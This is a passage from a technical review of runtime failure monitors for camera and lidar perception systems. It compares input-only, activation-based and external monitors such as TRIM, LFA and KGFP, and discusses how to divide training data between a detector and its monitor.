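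One of two direct ways to test for new information is to compare only inputs on which the system is about equally confident. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) did this for VGGT, a network that estimates camera positions and 3D geometry from images. They divided image pairs into four groups by VGGT's confidence, and their failure predictor still ranked failures well within every group. However, the predictor used VGGT's internal features, so it was not an input-only monitor.

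The other test is to add the new signal to a monitor that already has the system's outputs. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, did this for LaneSegNet, which maps road lanes from seven cameras. A monitor trained only on LaneSegNet's internal features predicted failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.780. One trained on its outputs reached 0.825, and adding the internal features brought no measurable improvement.

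The result also suggests that the drone monitor was compared with a weak baseline. The output monitor for LaneSegNet used 167 measurements, including the confidence, length and curvature of the predicted lanes. The drone monitor's baseline was a single number, mean depth variance, and a monitor trained on the whole depth map might have done much better. Daftry and colleagues expected that combining their monitor with the system's confidence would improve on both, but they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible, since ALERT had gained from such a combination.

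Even if the monitor has information that the system's confidence lacks, its errors may not be independent of the system's, because both depend on the same camera. The monitor also learned from labels based on the depth estimator's own failures, which allows it to predict those failures but ties it to that estimator. Daftry and colleagues call the approach system-agnostic but don't say whether they retrained the monitor for the other two estimators. If they didn't, its success with all three would suggest that it had learned which forest images are difficult in general.

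### Where the image itself is bad

The case for monitoring the input alone is strongest when the image contains little usable information. *Noctif3R* (Chauhan, Abhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SLAM systems on a robot's recording in which 86.5% of the frames were completely black. DROID-SLAM returned a position for all 1,178 frames it received. The robot had walked out and back, and the estimated path ended closer to its starting point, relative to its length, than the path estimated in the same room with the lights on. Judged by trajectory alone, the invented path could have seemed the better one, but a check of image brightness would have caught the problem immediately.

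Chauhan and colleagues also tried a "competence monitor" to predict silent failures in SLAM systems. In the darkest tests its AUROC was 0.500, the same as chance. A simple estimate of the light reaching the camera did better, took 1.7 milliseconds and needed 60 to 100 times less computation.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a similar failure in two models that answer questions about images. Their accuracy collapsed when images were severely underexposed, but their stated confidence and internal probabilities did not change. The paper recommends checking image quality before running the model.

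*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares several types of monitor for a detector used in aircraft landing. A monitor that detected unfamiliar inputs was better at rejecting corrupted images than one closely tied to the detector. According to the paper, this is because image corruption disturbs the detector and can also disturb a monitor tied to it, which is a direct argument for keeping the two separate. But the monitor for unfamiliar inputs also rejected many images that the detector handled well, especially those with fog or noise. Combining different types of monitor gave almost the sum of their separate gains.

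Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, built an input-only monitor for pedestrian detection. It works as follows:

1. A program measures 12 properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels.
2. A normalizing flow, a network that learns how likely different combinations of values are, compares them with the images in the detector's training set. It outputs a log-likelihood *L*, which is low for unusual images.
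3. The detector's confidence threshold is then set to ½ + ½ tanh(0.15 × (*L* − 33)), with a maximum of 0.7.

An image with an *L* of 33, roughly the median for the training set, gets a threshold of 0.5. If *L* is 23, the threshold falls to about 0.05, and the detector reports almost every candidate box. The monitor runs in parallel with the detector and works with different detectors, which don't need retraining.

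On images with a low *L*, the detector missed more pedestrians, but the pedestrians it did report were usually real. Low image quality therefore mostly went with silent failures. Lowering the threshold recovered some of them:

| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, with monitor | Precision, fixed threshold | Precision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
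| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

These gains are modest, and the comparison favours the monitor. The fixed threshold was 0.7, and the monitor could only lower it, so an increase in recall was almost guaranteed. A better test would compare the monitor with a lower fixed threshold that reduces precision by the same amount. Lowering the threshold also can't recover a pedestrian for whom the detector produces no candidate box.

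This monitor measures how unfamiliar an image is and is not trained on the detector's failures, so it can rate a dark image as good quality because the training data included many like it. It also scores the image as a whole, so a bright, sharp street scene can get a high score even if one pedestrian stands in deep shadow. Kees and colleagues leave such local problems to future work.

Tesla's degradation detection system also has to recognise poor visibility. NHTSA (2026) raised the estimated number of vehicles under investigation to about 3.2 million. CleanTechnica's *Is Tesla "Full Self Driving" adequate in the rain?* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the system, "both as originally deployed and later updated", fails in conditions such as glare.

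### Why image quality is not difficulty

At the same image quality, a task can be manageable on one dataset and impossible on another. Chauhan and colleagues estimated a camera's direction of movement from pairs of images in recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio of −15 decibels. The median error was 25 degrees on one dataset and 90 degrees, no better than chance, on two others.

Difficulty also depends on the perception system. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness to KITTI images and ran three detectors on them. For each of 4,201 weather settings, they recorded whether each detector reached an F1 score of 0.65. YOLO11s passed at 3,007 settings and RT-DETR-L at only 489. Yet in one combination of fog and darkness, RT-DETR-L passed with 0.667 while YOLO11s failed with 0.643.

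Li and colleagues then predicted whether a detector would pass at settings they had not used for fitting. Predictions based on the detector's own results were wrong 0.95% of the time, but the error rose to 34.50% when they were based on another detector's results, even though the images were the same. A monitor trained on one detector's failures may therefore be poor at predicting another's.

A new version of the same system can cause the same problem. When Rajule and colleagues ran MASt3R-SLAM with weights adapted to low light, it kept 201 frames of the dark recording for its map instead of 7. Its position estimates were still badly wrong, but it failed in a different way. An input-only monitor would have given both versions the same score.

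Li and colleagues also measured how much a single image helps predict failures. They took a clear image from a drive on which they had already tested other frames, and predicted the weather settings in which a given detector would fail on that view. Predictions based on the drive's average result alone were right 66.00% of the time. A network that also received features of the image was right 73.97% of the time, and adding results from similar-looking frames raised this to 77.76%. This last method still missed about 22% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of about 31%. The weather was simulated and the roads were already known, so prediction could be harder on a new road in real fog.

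Some failures cannot be predicted from any single image. Srinivasan and Nordström tested VGGT on 903 difficult pairs of images, such as a gate seen from the air and from the ground. It got the camera positions badly wrong on 35% of them. Image sharpness predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.577, and features computed from each image separately reached 0.650. VGGT's own confidence predicted them better, with an AUROC of 0.797.

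Not every input-only monitor has this limit. Srinivasan and Nordström only averaged the features of the two images, and a monitor trained to compare the images might do better. The optical-flow network in the drone monitor compared consecutive frames, which let it detect fast rotation.

Better measures of image quality may not be usable on a moving robot. *Data Quality Matters* (2025) compared several of them on altered driving images and found that LPIPS tracked the loss of performance best. LPIPS measures how far an altered image differs from the original, and a robot in fog has no fog-free image of the same scene to compare with.

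### Naming the cause

A robot cannot tell from a failure score alone what to do about the problem. *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View* (Hatfalvi, 2022), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, describes a monitor that also identifies a likely cause. The monitored system decides which blocks a robot can remove without destroying the structure. One part of the monitor classifies the type of blur, including types caused by lighting, because different types need different remedies. The robot might slow down for motion blur, for example, or turn on a light in the dark. Another part uses the direction of the light and the camera's angle of view to predict how well the perception system will perform.

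Hatfalvi reports that the combined monitor reduces risk in the block task. The monitor covers only three kinds of cause, so a dirty lens or a partly hidden block may still lead to a failure it cannot explain.

General-purpose models could in principle name any cause, but they have done this badly. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested two vision-language models on explaining why a robot had failed to detect an object. One was right 8% of the time and the other was never right. They blamed the gripper or the arm's movement, and never mentioned lighting when the scene was dim. When they could choose from a list of possible causes, they were right about 40% of the time. This rose to 90% and 100% when the researchers described the relevant fact about the scene in a sentence. The models could therefore reason from that fact once they had it, but mostly failed to find it in the image.

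Identifying the cause is also not enough to predict whether the detector will fail. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) applied 17 kinds of degradation to images and measured how a person detector's recall and false alarms changed. Knowing whether two degradations belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, barely helped to predict whether they affected the detector similarly (AUROC about 0.55). A robot can slow down as soon as its monitor detects motion blur, but engineers have to test its particular detector to find out how much blur makes it fail.

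## Using the detector's activations or a second pretrained model

An input-only monitor has to learn from images alone how a particular detector will behave. The detector's activations record part of that behaviour directly, and most recent monitors for vehicle perception take them as input instead of the raw sensor data.

The backbone, the large network that does most of a detector's computation, processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a stack of maps called channels. A channel has high values wherever the layer detects a certain pattern, such as an edge in an early layer or a wheel in a later one. The last part of the detector turns these maps into boxes around objects.

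### What a monitor gains and gives up

Using the detector's activations takes little extra computation, because the detector has to compute them anyway. Unlike confidence scores, activations are also available where the detector outputs no box. For example, a half-hidden pedestrian may raise some values in the backbone without producing a box that scores above the cut-off, and a monitor could detect that.

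It is less clear how much activations add to a good monitor of the outputs. Advani and colleagues found no measurable benefit for lane maps, but *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) reports that adding internal features helped identify a detector's wrong boxes in 15 of 16 conditions. The features helped in every condition for boxes on empty background, duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes, but in only two conditions for misclassified objects. These are all errors in boxes the detector produced, so the result doesn't show whether activations reveal missed objects.

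A monitor that reads only the detector's activations has no independent view of the scene. Suppose two frames are identical except that one contains a pedestrian in the dark, and the detector's first layers produce the same activations for both. The monitor must then give both frames the same score. It can still raise an alarm on both if the activations indicate a dark street and the detector often misses people on dark streets. That alarm would be a response to the dark street, since the activations contain no trace of the pedestrian.

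An external monitor doesn't have this limit. In principle, it has at least as much information as an activation monitor, because the detector computes its activations from the same image. But it has to use a limited number of labelled failures to learn how the detector processes an image, while an activation monitor gets much of this information directly from the activations. Keeping the monitor separate therefore makes it less accurate.

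### Predicting accuracy from the last layer

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) trained a monitor to predict when a detector's accuracy on a single frame, measured by mean average precision (mAP), would fall below a threshold. mAP is average precision averaged over the object classes. It falls when the detector reports an object that isn't there or misplaces a box, as well as when it misses an object.

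The monitored system was Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera-based detector. The monitor computed the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of the detector's backbone. A small network then used these values to classify the frame as a success or a failure. Its AUROC was between 0.795 and 0.902 when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images.

Rahman and colleagues also ranked frames by the number of boxes with a confidence above 0.5, a much simpler signal that would have done about as well on KITTI if the ranking were reversed. The counts gave AUROCs of 0.128 and 0.110 with two versions of the detector. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so the reversed counts would have scored 0.872 and 0.890, compared with 0.902 and 0.846 for the activation monitor. The monitor may therefore have learned little more on KITTI than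 how many objects are in view. On BDD, a larger and more varied set of American driving images, the reversed count would have reached only about 0.63, well below the activation monitor's 0.820 and 0.795.

The same group's next monitor averaged over ten frames at a time, because the mAP can change a lot between two nearly identical frames and cause needless alarms. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub used all the backbone's convolutional layers to predict whether the mAP over the window would fall below 0.4. Across two detectors and four combinations of datasets, the AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.929. A monitor that used only the last layer scored between 0.560 and 0.746.

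These results look robust because neither the detector nor the monitor was trained on the test dataset. But some of the published figures contradict each other. In one test on KITTI, the monitor caught 95.3% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, yet the same table lists a false-alarm rate of 10.9% for catching 95%, which should be no higher than 5%.

### When the monitor misses the same people in the dark

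In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) kept the whole map from each channel of the last layer. They set the lowest values (75% on BDD and 90% on KITTI) to zero before passing the maps to their monitor, hoping that a simpler pattern would be easier to learn from. They counted a frame as a failure if its mAP was below 0.5.

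Across three detectors and two datasets, the activation-based monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.768 to 0.920. A baseline monitor instead combined simple image measurements, such as the number of corners, with the number, size and confidence of the detector's boxes. It scored between 0.572 and 0.666 in the four tests that included it. A modern network trained on the image itself would have been a stronger baseline than these hand-made features.

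The activation monitors did badly on unfamiliar data. For two of the detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues trained four versions of the monitor on KITTI and tested them on BDD, then did the reverse. Half of the 16 results were below chance. One monitor trained on BDD and tested on KITTI missed 99.9% of the failures. The versions that did best in these tests used only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel, and they scored no more than 0.657.

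One of the four adapted Rahman's all-layer network but left out the ten-frame window, and it scored between 0.332 and 0.500. The original did far better on new datasets. The window may explain the difference, or the artificial fog, snow and rain that Rahman and colleagues added to their training images may, but neither group tested these explanations.

In a KITTI street scene from the same paper, the detector and monitor both failed, which is the shared error that a separate monitor should prevent. Faster R-CNN missed a pedestrian on the street, as well as a cyclist and another pedestrian in poor light, and the monitor reported no error. Yatbaz and colleagues take this as a sign that misses in dark areas have little effect on the monitor's output. This single frame doesn't show whether the activations contained no information about the people or the monitor failed to use it. In another scene,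 the monitor failed to flag a missed pedestrian who was far away and close to several detected objects.

### Where in the network the signal is strongest

The detector's last layer is not always the best one for a monitor to read. Lidar data is mostly empty space, so fewer than 1% of the values in a lidar detector's last layer may be nonzero. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared monitors that read different stages of two lidar detectors. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed even one object.

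| Stage read by the monitor | AUROC, PointPillars on KITTI | AUROC, CenterPoint on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded point cloud, before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| All three together | 0.831 | 0.929 |
| Mean, maximum and standard deviation of last layer | 0.600 | 0.732 |

The monitor that used the encoded point cloud had almost the same information as an input-only monitor, and it performed best or close to best on both datasets. This suggests that a lidar monitor loses little performance by working close to the raw data. However, the monitor wasn't fully external, because the detector's first stage encoded the points. It also needed about ten times as much computation as the monitor that used the middle layer, because the early feature maps are larger.

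The drop at the last layer fits the idea that a detector discards useful information from layer to layer. By the last layer, it keeps mainly what it needs to draw boxes, and it may have already treated an object it is about to miss as background.

### TRIM, step by step

TRIM, which appeared in October 2026, combines several of these ideas. It summarises each channel with a few statistics, as Rahman's first monitor did, reads several layers, and follows them over time. Yatbaz and colleagues built it for CenterPoint, whose weights they left unchanged. It works as follows:

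1. CenterPoint processes a lidar frame as usual. TRIM copies the activations at three points: the first block of the backbone (128 channels), the second block (256 channels) and the neck (256 channels), which prepares the backbone's maps for the final stage.
2. For each channel, TRIM computes five statistics over the whole map: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, the 5th percentile and the 95th percentile.
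3. It scales the statistics from each of the three points to the same overall length, so that none of them dominates, and joins them into one list. The list has 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers.
4. The lists for the current frame and the three before it, covering 1.5 seconds, go into a small temporal network. This compresses each list to 128 numbers and combines them with two convolutions over time, which use only present and past frames.
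5. The network outputs the probability that CenterPoint has missed something in the current frame.

The temporal network is very small. Its best version runs in 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to copy the activations and compute the statistics.

The training labels come from the corridor rule described earlier, which is lenient in two ways. Any box with a confidence above 0.1 counts as a detection, so a pedestrian with a score of 0.15 counts as found even if the planner ignores boxes below 0.3. The box also only has to have the right category and be within 3 metres of the pedestrian, so one 2.5 metres away counts. A box 4 metres away makes the frame a failure, just as a complete miss does, and the monitor can't distinguish the two.

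Reducing a map to five statistics discards all information about where things are. Suppose a channel has 16,000 cells and a partly visible pedestrian raises the values in 10 of them. The mean barely changes, and neither does the 95th percentile, which depends on the top 800 cells. The maximum changes only if the pedestrian produces the strongest response in the whole map, which is unlikely when there are clearly visible cars on the same street. TRIM is therefore better suited to recognising the kind of scene in which CenterPoint misses people than to finding traces of a particular person.

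### How well TRIM predicts misses

Yatbaz and colleagues compared TRIM with simpler methods on 150 driving scenes that they had kept out of its training:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence in the frame | 0.436 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest failure-free training frames | 0.617 |
| TRIM with one frame | 0.686 |
| TRIM with four frames | 0.704 |

The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a frame's 3,200 numbers are from those of frames on which CenterPoint succeeded. It uses no examples of failure, so it tests only how unfamiliar the activations are. It scored 0.617, so unfamiliarity is a weak predictor of failure. Training on labelled failures gave a better score.

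To catch 95% of failures, TRIM would have to raise false alarms on about three quarters of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe it as a low-compute signal to combine with other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

Using four frames raised the AUROC by 0.018. The two versions were otherwise identical, and repeated training runs varied by only a few thousandths, but those runs all used the same test scenes. With 918 failures among 6,019 frames, the choice of test frames alone would move each AUROC by roughly 0.01, even if neighbouring frames were independent, which they aren't. Both versions ran on the same frames, so the difference between them is more reliable than this variation would imply, but it is still small. Longer windows added little more. With all three points, the AUROC was 0.679 for one frame, 0.694 for two and 0.697 for eight.

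The best version of TRIM left out the neck and used only 1,920 numbers per frame:

| Activations used, with four frames | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First block | 0.661 |
| Second block | 0.694 |
| Neck | 0.637 |
| First and second blocks | 0.704 |
| First block and neck | 0.667 |
| Second block and neck | 0.685 |
| All three | 0.692 |

The neck, which is closest to the detector's output, was the weakest source of activations, and adding it to the two blocks made the monitor worse. This agrees with the earlier lidar study. But the first block was weaker than the second, so the earliest activations aren't the best choice when the monitor receives only summary statistics.

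The 0.704 here is not comparable with the 0.933 in the earlier study, although both studies monitored CenterPoint on nuScenes. The earlier monitor received whole maps, and its labels counted a missed object anywhere around the car, so it could raise its score by recognising crowded streets. TRIM's labels remove much of that advantage.

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained the version of TRIM with all three points to predict the label of a later frame. Its AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. Some failures persist across these intervals. If CenterPoint has missed a parked motorcycle, it will probably still be missing it a second later, so a monitor that detects the current miss will get the later frame right too. The labels record only whether something was missed, not which object, so these scores don't show how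 well TRIM would warn of a new failure.

### Learning which layers to trust

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) monitors camera-based detectors and learns how much weight to give each of four layers in the detector's backbone. The method, short for "layer feature attention", takes the mean of every channel in these layers and converts each layer's means into a list of the same length. A small transformer learns the weights and combines the lists into a single prediction of whether the detector failed on the frame. A frame counts as a failure if the detector missed any object in it.

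Keser and Knoll tested LFA on Faster R-CNN and on DETR, a detector built around a transformer. They compared it with several monitors, including one that used only the last layer:

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Miss rate, last layer | Miss rate, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
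| BDD, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in every case, but with DETR on KITTI it missed more than three times as many failures as the last-layer monitor. The miss rate depends on the threshold in use, so a monitor that ranks frames better can still miss more failures. The 3.1% miss rate in the bottom row calls for the same caution, because a monitor with an AUROC of 0.716 can miss so few failures only by raising an alarm on a large share of the good frames.

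The layer with the most weight depended on the dataset. With Faster R-CNN, LFA gave half of its weight to the second of the four layers on KITTI and two thirds to the third layer on BDD. The first layer got almost no weight on either dataset. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper layers are more reliable when weather and lighting vary, as they do in BDD. When they replaced the learned weights with a plain average over the layers, the AUROC on KITTI fell only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.820, but the miss rate rose from 19.9% to 27.8%.

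On BDD with DETR, another baseline, SF, came within 0.007 of LFA's AUROC, but it is uncertain whether SF uses confidence scores or activations. *LFA* describes it as using only the detector's confidence scores, in which case access to four internal layers would have improved AUROC very little. However, Yatbaz and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the activation statistics from Rahman's first monitor, and *LFA* cites the same source for this baseline and for learning from activations.

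### Checking the detector against a general-purpose model

A monitor could also bring in knowledge that the detector never had. DINO is a vision model that learned general features from a large collection of photographs without any labels. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, or KGFP, compared DINO's description of an image with the activations of YOLOv8, a fast camera-based detector. KGFP predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed any person in the image:

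1. YOLOv8 produces activation maps at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects. KGFP merges them.
2. DINO reduces the whole image to a single list of 768 numbers.
3. A transformer refines the merged YOLOv8 maps, partly by drawing on DINO's list.
4. Two small networks turn the refined maps and DINO's list into two lists of 64 numbers each, *a* and *b*.
5. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

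YOLOv8 and DINO stay fixed. Training adjusts only the parts between them, so that the score is high for images in which YOLOv8 found every person and low for the rest. The images came from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and YOLOv8 had already trained on these same images.

KGFP accepts images that score above a threshold and rejects the others. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation images. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the test images that KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% of the people in all the test images. KGFP's AUROC was 0.929.

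KGFP only removed images on which YOLOv8 had done badly, and did not make YOLOv8 better at finding people. A monitor can also score higher on this measure by rejecting crowds. Suppose a detector finds nine of the ten people in ten single-person photographs, and ten of the 20 people in a photograph of a crowd. It has found 19 of 30 people, or 63%. Rejecting the crowd photograph raises this to nine of ten, or 90%. The COCO test images contain four people on average, so some of KGFP's gain may come from recognising crowds. Comparison with a baseline that counted YOLOv8's boxes would have shown how much.

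Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same threshold for six unfamiliar kinds of image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. The average AUROC fell to 0.803. The paper's conclusion gives recall as 85% on both ordinary images and new domains, but its results table gives an average of 34.2% for the new domains, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. KGFP could still rank these images fairly well, but YOLOv8 missed so many people in them that even the images KGFP accepted contained many misses. Bad weather, the category closest to driving, was the easiest of the six, and KGFP raised recall there from 66.1% to 71.4%.

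### Why agreement can be misleading

The paper argues that KGFP is cautious by design. If either network receives an input it can't handle, the two lists should diverge. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine would practically never reach the threshold of 0.843.

This argument holds only if a failing network produces something like random numbers. On a dark street, YOLOv8 and DINO may both represent the image as an ordinary empty road, and KGFP may have learned to match these two representations. MASt3R-SLAM's internal check failed in a similar way when its two predictions agreed more in the dark than in good light. KGFP compares two different networks, which should make this less likely, but both receive the same image. The YOLOv8 list also already includes information from DINO's before the comparison, so the two are not independent.

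*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) predicts failures in classifiers that assign a single category to an image. A language model lists visible attributes of each category, such as whiskers for a cat. A second classifier then learns to describe images by those attributes, using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. If it disagrees with the original classifier about an image, DECIDER predicts a failure.

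The second classifier is meant to catch errors made when the first has learned the wrong cue. One test used photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. A classifier that relies on the background will label a duck in a forest a land bird, while the second classifier should use the bird itself. During training, Subramanyam and colleagues gave extra weight to images that both classifiers got wrong, which discourages shared errors.

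The two classifiers are not fully separate, however, because the second starts from the first one's early activations instead of from the image. When both are ResNets, a common type of image network, the output of the first classifier's first block goes into the second classifier's second block. Neither classifier can then use information that the first block discarded, so they may agree on the same mistake.

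### The price of separation

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained an external monitor, which uses DINO's list alone and nothing from YOLOv8, with the same labels. In the images it accepted, YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people. This was 4.8 percentage points better than with no monitor, while KGFP's improvement was 20.2 points. Separating the monitor from YOLOv8 appears to have removed three quarters of the benefit. In bad weather, the DINO-only monitor was slightly worse than no monitor, at 65.2% against 66.1%.

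Separating the monitor from the detector probably hurts performance less than this comparison suggests, because the DINO-only monitor had a disadvantage unrelated to separation. It received only a single summary of the whole image, which may omit a small person in the background. KGFP also had YOLOv8's detailed maps, the finest of which divides the image into an 80 by 80 grid. An external monitor with its own detailed maps might do much better.

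The experiment also lacks a monitor trained on YOLOv8's activations alone with the same labels, so it doesn't measure how much DINO contributes to KGFP. In one test, replacing DINO with any of three other general-purpose models lowered recall only from 85.1% to between 84.4% and 84.8%, so the choice of DINO in particular may matter little.

Rahman's first monitor allows a fairer comparison. Rahman and colleagues tested it with Faster R-CNN's own activations and with features from two separate networks, one trained to recognise objects (on ImageNet) and one trained to recognise types of place (on Places365). All three monitors in the table below use the mean of each channel in the last layer, so they differ mainly in which network the features come from. The detector had either a smaller (ResNet-18) or a larger (ResNet-50) backbone.

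| Training data → test data | Backbone | AUROC, detector's activations | AUROC, object network | AUROC, place network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI | Smaller | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.799 |
| KITTI → KITTI | Larger | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| BDD → BDD | Smaller | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| BDD → BDD | Larger | 0.777 | 0.734 | 0.744 |
| BDD → KITTI | Smaller | 0.665 | 0.629 | 0.624 |
| BDD → KITTI | Larger | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
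| KITTI → BDD | Smaller | 0.831 | 0.663 | 0.837 |
| KITTI → BDD | Larger | 0.753 | 0.578 | 0.637 |

The detector's own activations did best in six of the eight cases. The gap between them and the better of the two separate networks was typically about 0.03, although it reached 0.116 in the last row. This comparison slightly favors the separate networks because the better one is picked after the results are known. Adding the maximum and standard deviation improved the results from the detector's activations in every case, but Rahman and colleagues did not try this for the separate networks.

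A network trained only to classify scenes, such as kitchens and streets, predicted a detector's failures surprisingly well. Failure prediction on these datasets must therefore largely consist of recognising difficult scenes, which a separate network can do without access to the detector. However, the separate networks were no more robust to new data, and with the larger backbone they lost more accuracy than predictors using the detector's activations when the test data changed.

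An AUROC also doesn't show which failures a monitor misses. Suppose an activation monitor catches 80 of 100 failures and an external monitor catches 70. If the external monitor catches 15 of the 20 failures that the activation monitor misses, it adds more protection than a second activation monitor that catches 80 but misses nearly the same 20. A somewhat less accurate monitor could therefore be worth adding if it misses different failures.

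Keeping the monitor separate also adds computing time. KGFP has to run DINO on every image alongside YOLOv8, and Zimmermann and colleagues describe the overhead as significant. They suggest checking only some video frames, but a monitor that skips frames will detect some failures late.

However, a monitor that reads activations depends on one version of the detector. *Tri-Info* (2026) describes how, when a robot-control model or its task changes, a monitor fitted to the old model's internal features treats almost every run as unfamiliar, and its score no longer separates success from failure. Retraining a detector can change what each channel responds to, so engineers may have to retrain an activation monitor after every update. An external monitor still receives the same kind of input, although its old failure labels may not match the new detector's failures.

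## Dividing the data between the detector and the monitor

Engineers also have to choose which images to use for collecting a monitor's failure labels. The easiest choice is the detector's own training set, because it is already annotated. But a detector makes unusually few errors on images it has trained on, as with the driving network of Hecker and colleagues.

### How training images hide errors

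The image classifier in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Errors are usually much more common on new images. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that got 4.44% of its training images wrong, but 34.04% of images it had not seen.

The detector's remaining errors on its training images may also differ in kind from its errors on new images. Suppose a detector tends to miss pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars. It can memorise the half-hidden pedestrians in its training images and find all of them, while still missing people it could not learn to find, such as somebody ten pixels high. A monitor trained on these images would learn to flag tiny figures but not half-hidden ones, although the detector will often miss half-hidden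 pedestrians on a new street.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem for any trained system. The monitor should learn the system's expected error on new inputs. But training makes the system's errors on its training inputs small, so a monitor that learns from those inputs will generally underestimate the error on new ones.

### Reusing, holding out or cross-fitting

Engineers can divide the data in three ways:

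- **Reuse.** The detector trains on all the images, and the monitor learns from the detector's results on the same images.
- **Hold out.** The detector trains on some of the images, and the monitor learns from its results on the rest.
- **Cross-fit.** Engineers divide the images into, say, five parts and train five temporary detectors, each on four of the parts. Each temporary detector then labels the part it did not see. The detector for the vehicle trains on everything.

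Suppose there are 10,000 annotated images. A detector trained on all of them fails on 2% of its training images and 10% of new ones, while a detector trained on 8,000 fails on 11% of new ones.

| | Reuse | Hold out 2,000 | Cross-fit in five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's detector trains on | 10,000 images | 8,000 images | 10,000 images |
| Its failure rate on new images | 10% | 11% | 10% |
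| Images for the monitor | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures among them | 200 | 220 | 1,100 |
| Detectors to train | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Holding out a fifth of the images provides about as many failures to train the monitor on as reusing them all, and these failures are typical of new images. However, it makes the detector worse, with 10 more failures in every 1,000 new images. Cross-fitting avoids this drawback and provides five times as many failures for training the monitor, but takes about six times as much computing. All three options need a test set that neither the detector nor the monitor was trained on.

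The computing needed for repeated training is a serious obstacle to cross-fitting large detectors. *Performance, Successes and Limitations of Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation of Multiple Defects* (2021) notes that researchers rarely use cross-validation, which also requires repeated training, in object detection because the datasets are so large. In its own five-way test on a small set of microscope images, the errors on the worst split were 1.5 to 2.5 times those on the best. With little data, the temporary detectors in cross-fitting may therefore differ a lot from each other and from the detector that goes into the vehicle.

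Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, used cross-fitting to monitor segmentation networks for street scenes, which assign a category such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The Cityscapes dataset has only 2,975 training images, so they divided them into four parts. Each temporary network trained on three parts, about 2,230 images, and supplied failure labels for the remaining 745. The monitor therefore had labels for the whole training set, but the paper does not compare the result with reusing or holding out data.

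Cross-fitting works better for an external monitor than for one that reads the detector's activations. Five separately trained detectors can use the same channel for different patterns, so their activations do not form one consistent training set. Taking the activations from the final detector instead brings back the problem that cross-fitting was meant to avoid, because that detector has trained on all the images.

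"Separate" data here means only images that the detector has not trained on. These images may still come from the same city and the same summer as the training images. If they do, they give the monitor a fair sample of the detector's failures in that city, but no examples of conditions missing from the detector's training data. Covering those conditions requires collecting data from other places or seasons.

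### What KGFP and TRIM did

Zimmermann and colleagues reused YOLOv8's training data for KGFP, the monitor that compares YOLOv8's activations with a general-purpose model. They took the 64,115 COCO training images that contain people, trained KGFP on 90% of them and set its alarm threshold on the remaining 10%. YOLOv8 had also been trained on that 10%, so the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on images the detector was trained on, and the rate on new images may be different.

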